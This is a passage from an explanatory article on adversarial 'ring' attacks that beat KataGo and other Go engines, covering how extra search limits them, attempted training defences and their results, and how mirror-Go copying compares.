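To test whether the ring itself mattered, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a stone or two, enough to break the ring without changing the safety of any group or the best next moves. Many KataGo networks evaluated these positions very differently. Inside the network, the differences were concentrated in a few channels at layer 26, the same channels that changed most when KataGo trained on ring positions. This is good evidence that the network processes rings incorrectly, though it doesn't establish Wu's explanation.

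More search helps. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo then searched those positions with more visits.

| Visits | Positions, out of 10, where KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

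An attacker can make up for this by setting deeper traps. The ten positions came from an earlier version of the attack, which trained against victims with up to 256 visits, while the final version trained against victims with up to 131,072. In a sample of 25 wins by each version, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of the ring rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The expert also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five.

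The attacker's training history shows the same pattern. At one stage, the attacker consistently beat Latest-def when it played without search, but almost never won when Latest-def used 4,096 visits. It won by trapping large groups that were short of liberties, usually with the capture only one move away. The ring attacks that replaced this strategy did well against search only after the attacker learned to set traps at least three moves deep.

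Several Go programs have the flaw, and humans can exploit it too. The original ring attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo without training against either. The team's Go expert learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won a game after giving the KataGo bot nine handicap stones.

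### Training KataGo against the attacks

If the value network is the problem, better training is the natural remedy. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He spent hours adding contrasting pairs, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or eyes. By May 2023 the original attacker won 5.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against KataGo using 1,600 visits.

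The fix did not last once Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, for about 1,155 V100 GPU-days. The attacker then won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but on the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the older network, Latest, at 4,096 visits fell from 97 to 56 percent, so it had partly specialised in beating the new one.

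Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with later networks and two other defences. The first was iterated training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the ring error. The table shows how well new ring attackers did.

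| Defended engine | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from the newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| Iterated training, final round | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Not given | 78% |

All of these attackers won by capturing a ring, although the rings differed in size and in the shape of the group inside. The researchers say these differences are subtle to a person and hardly change how difficult the defence is. A person could defend by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured.

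In iterated training, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against, usually in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits. But training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so the defenders saw relatively few kinds of attack. The process also seems to have weakened the defender's ordinary play. The original undefended network won 66 percent of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

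One of the new attackers won 81 percent of games against the final defender at 512 visits of search but only 4 percent at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how this attacker induces KataGo to form bamboo joints, usually a strong connecting shape, and then links them into a ring. More search can therefore quickly weaken a ring attack too. How much search helps depends on how well the attacker hides the capture, and this one stopped improving before it learned to hide it from a large search.

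The vision transformer result suggests that the convolutional design isn't the main cause. The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. Self-play is a more likely cause, since neither side has much reason to build a ring that both value networks already rate as safe. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would fix the problem.

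In the version published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the three defences withstands attackers that adapt to it. The strongest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so current networks could be more robust. So far, it has been easier to defend against a fixed attack than against an attacker who keeps training.

### Where mirror Go fits

At ordinary komi, the hand-written mirror program looks most like the pass attack, because a small amount of search stopped both. They may be similar partly because early passing probably gave the mirror program some of its wins.

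The mirror result is much less informative than the others because nobody has trained a copier against a searching engine. If Wang and colleagues had stopped training the ring attacker when it still lost to a victim using 4,096 visits, they could easily have concluded that search stops the attack. The pass attack also did far better against a victim using eight visits once the attacker took the victim's search into account, and the mirror program doesn't predict the victim's moves at all.

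Training a copier would be fairly simple with the same method. The attacker would have to copy by rotation for a minimum number of moves and could then choose when to stop. Without that minimum, training would probably produce another ring attacker, since ring attacks win so often. The researchers could raise the victim's visits in steps, as they did for the ring attack, and see where the copier stops improving.

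Whether such a copier would survive heavy search depends mostly on the value network. Nobody has shown an error on symmetric positions comparable to the one on rings. A test could take positions from copied games just before the fight reaches tengen and compare the network's estimate with that of a very long search. If a few hundred visits were usually enough to bring the two into agreement, ordinary search could handle copying. If they still disagreed after 100,000 visits, the weakness would have something in common with the ring attack. A long search can also be wrong, as KataGo was about some rings after a billion visits, so a strong player should check the critical positions as well.

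Wang and Wu think the usual defence against copying works by accident, and there is one measured example of an accidental defence. An early, weak KataGo network became harder for the ring attacker to beat as the attacker trained against stronger networks. Wang and colleagues think the weak network didn't see the traps but played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the large group. Stronger networks made fewer of these moves and lost more often.

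An engine's playing style could also matter against a mirror player. An engine that prefers to settle each corner quietly might be far into the game before any of its good moves involves the centre, and the search budget would matter most in the few positions where tengen, the centre point, is worth taking.
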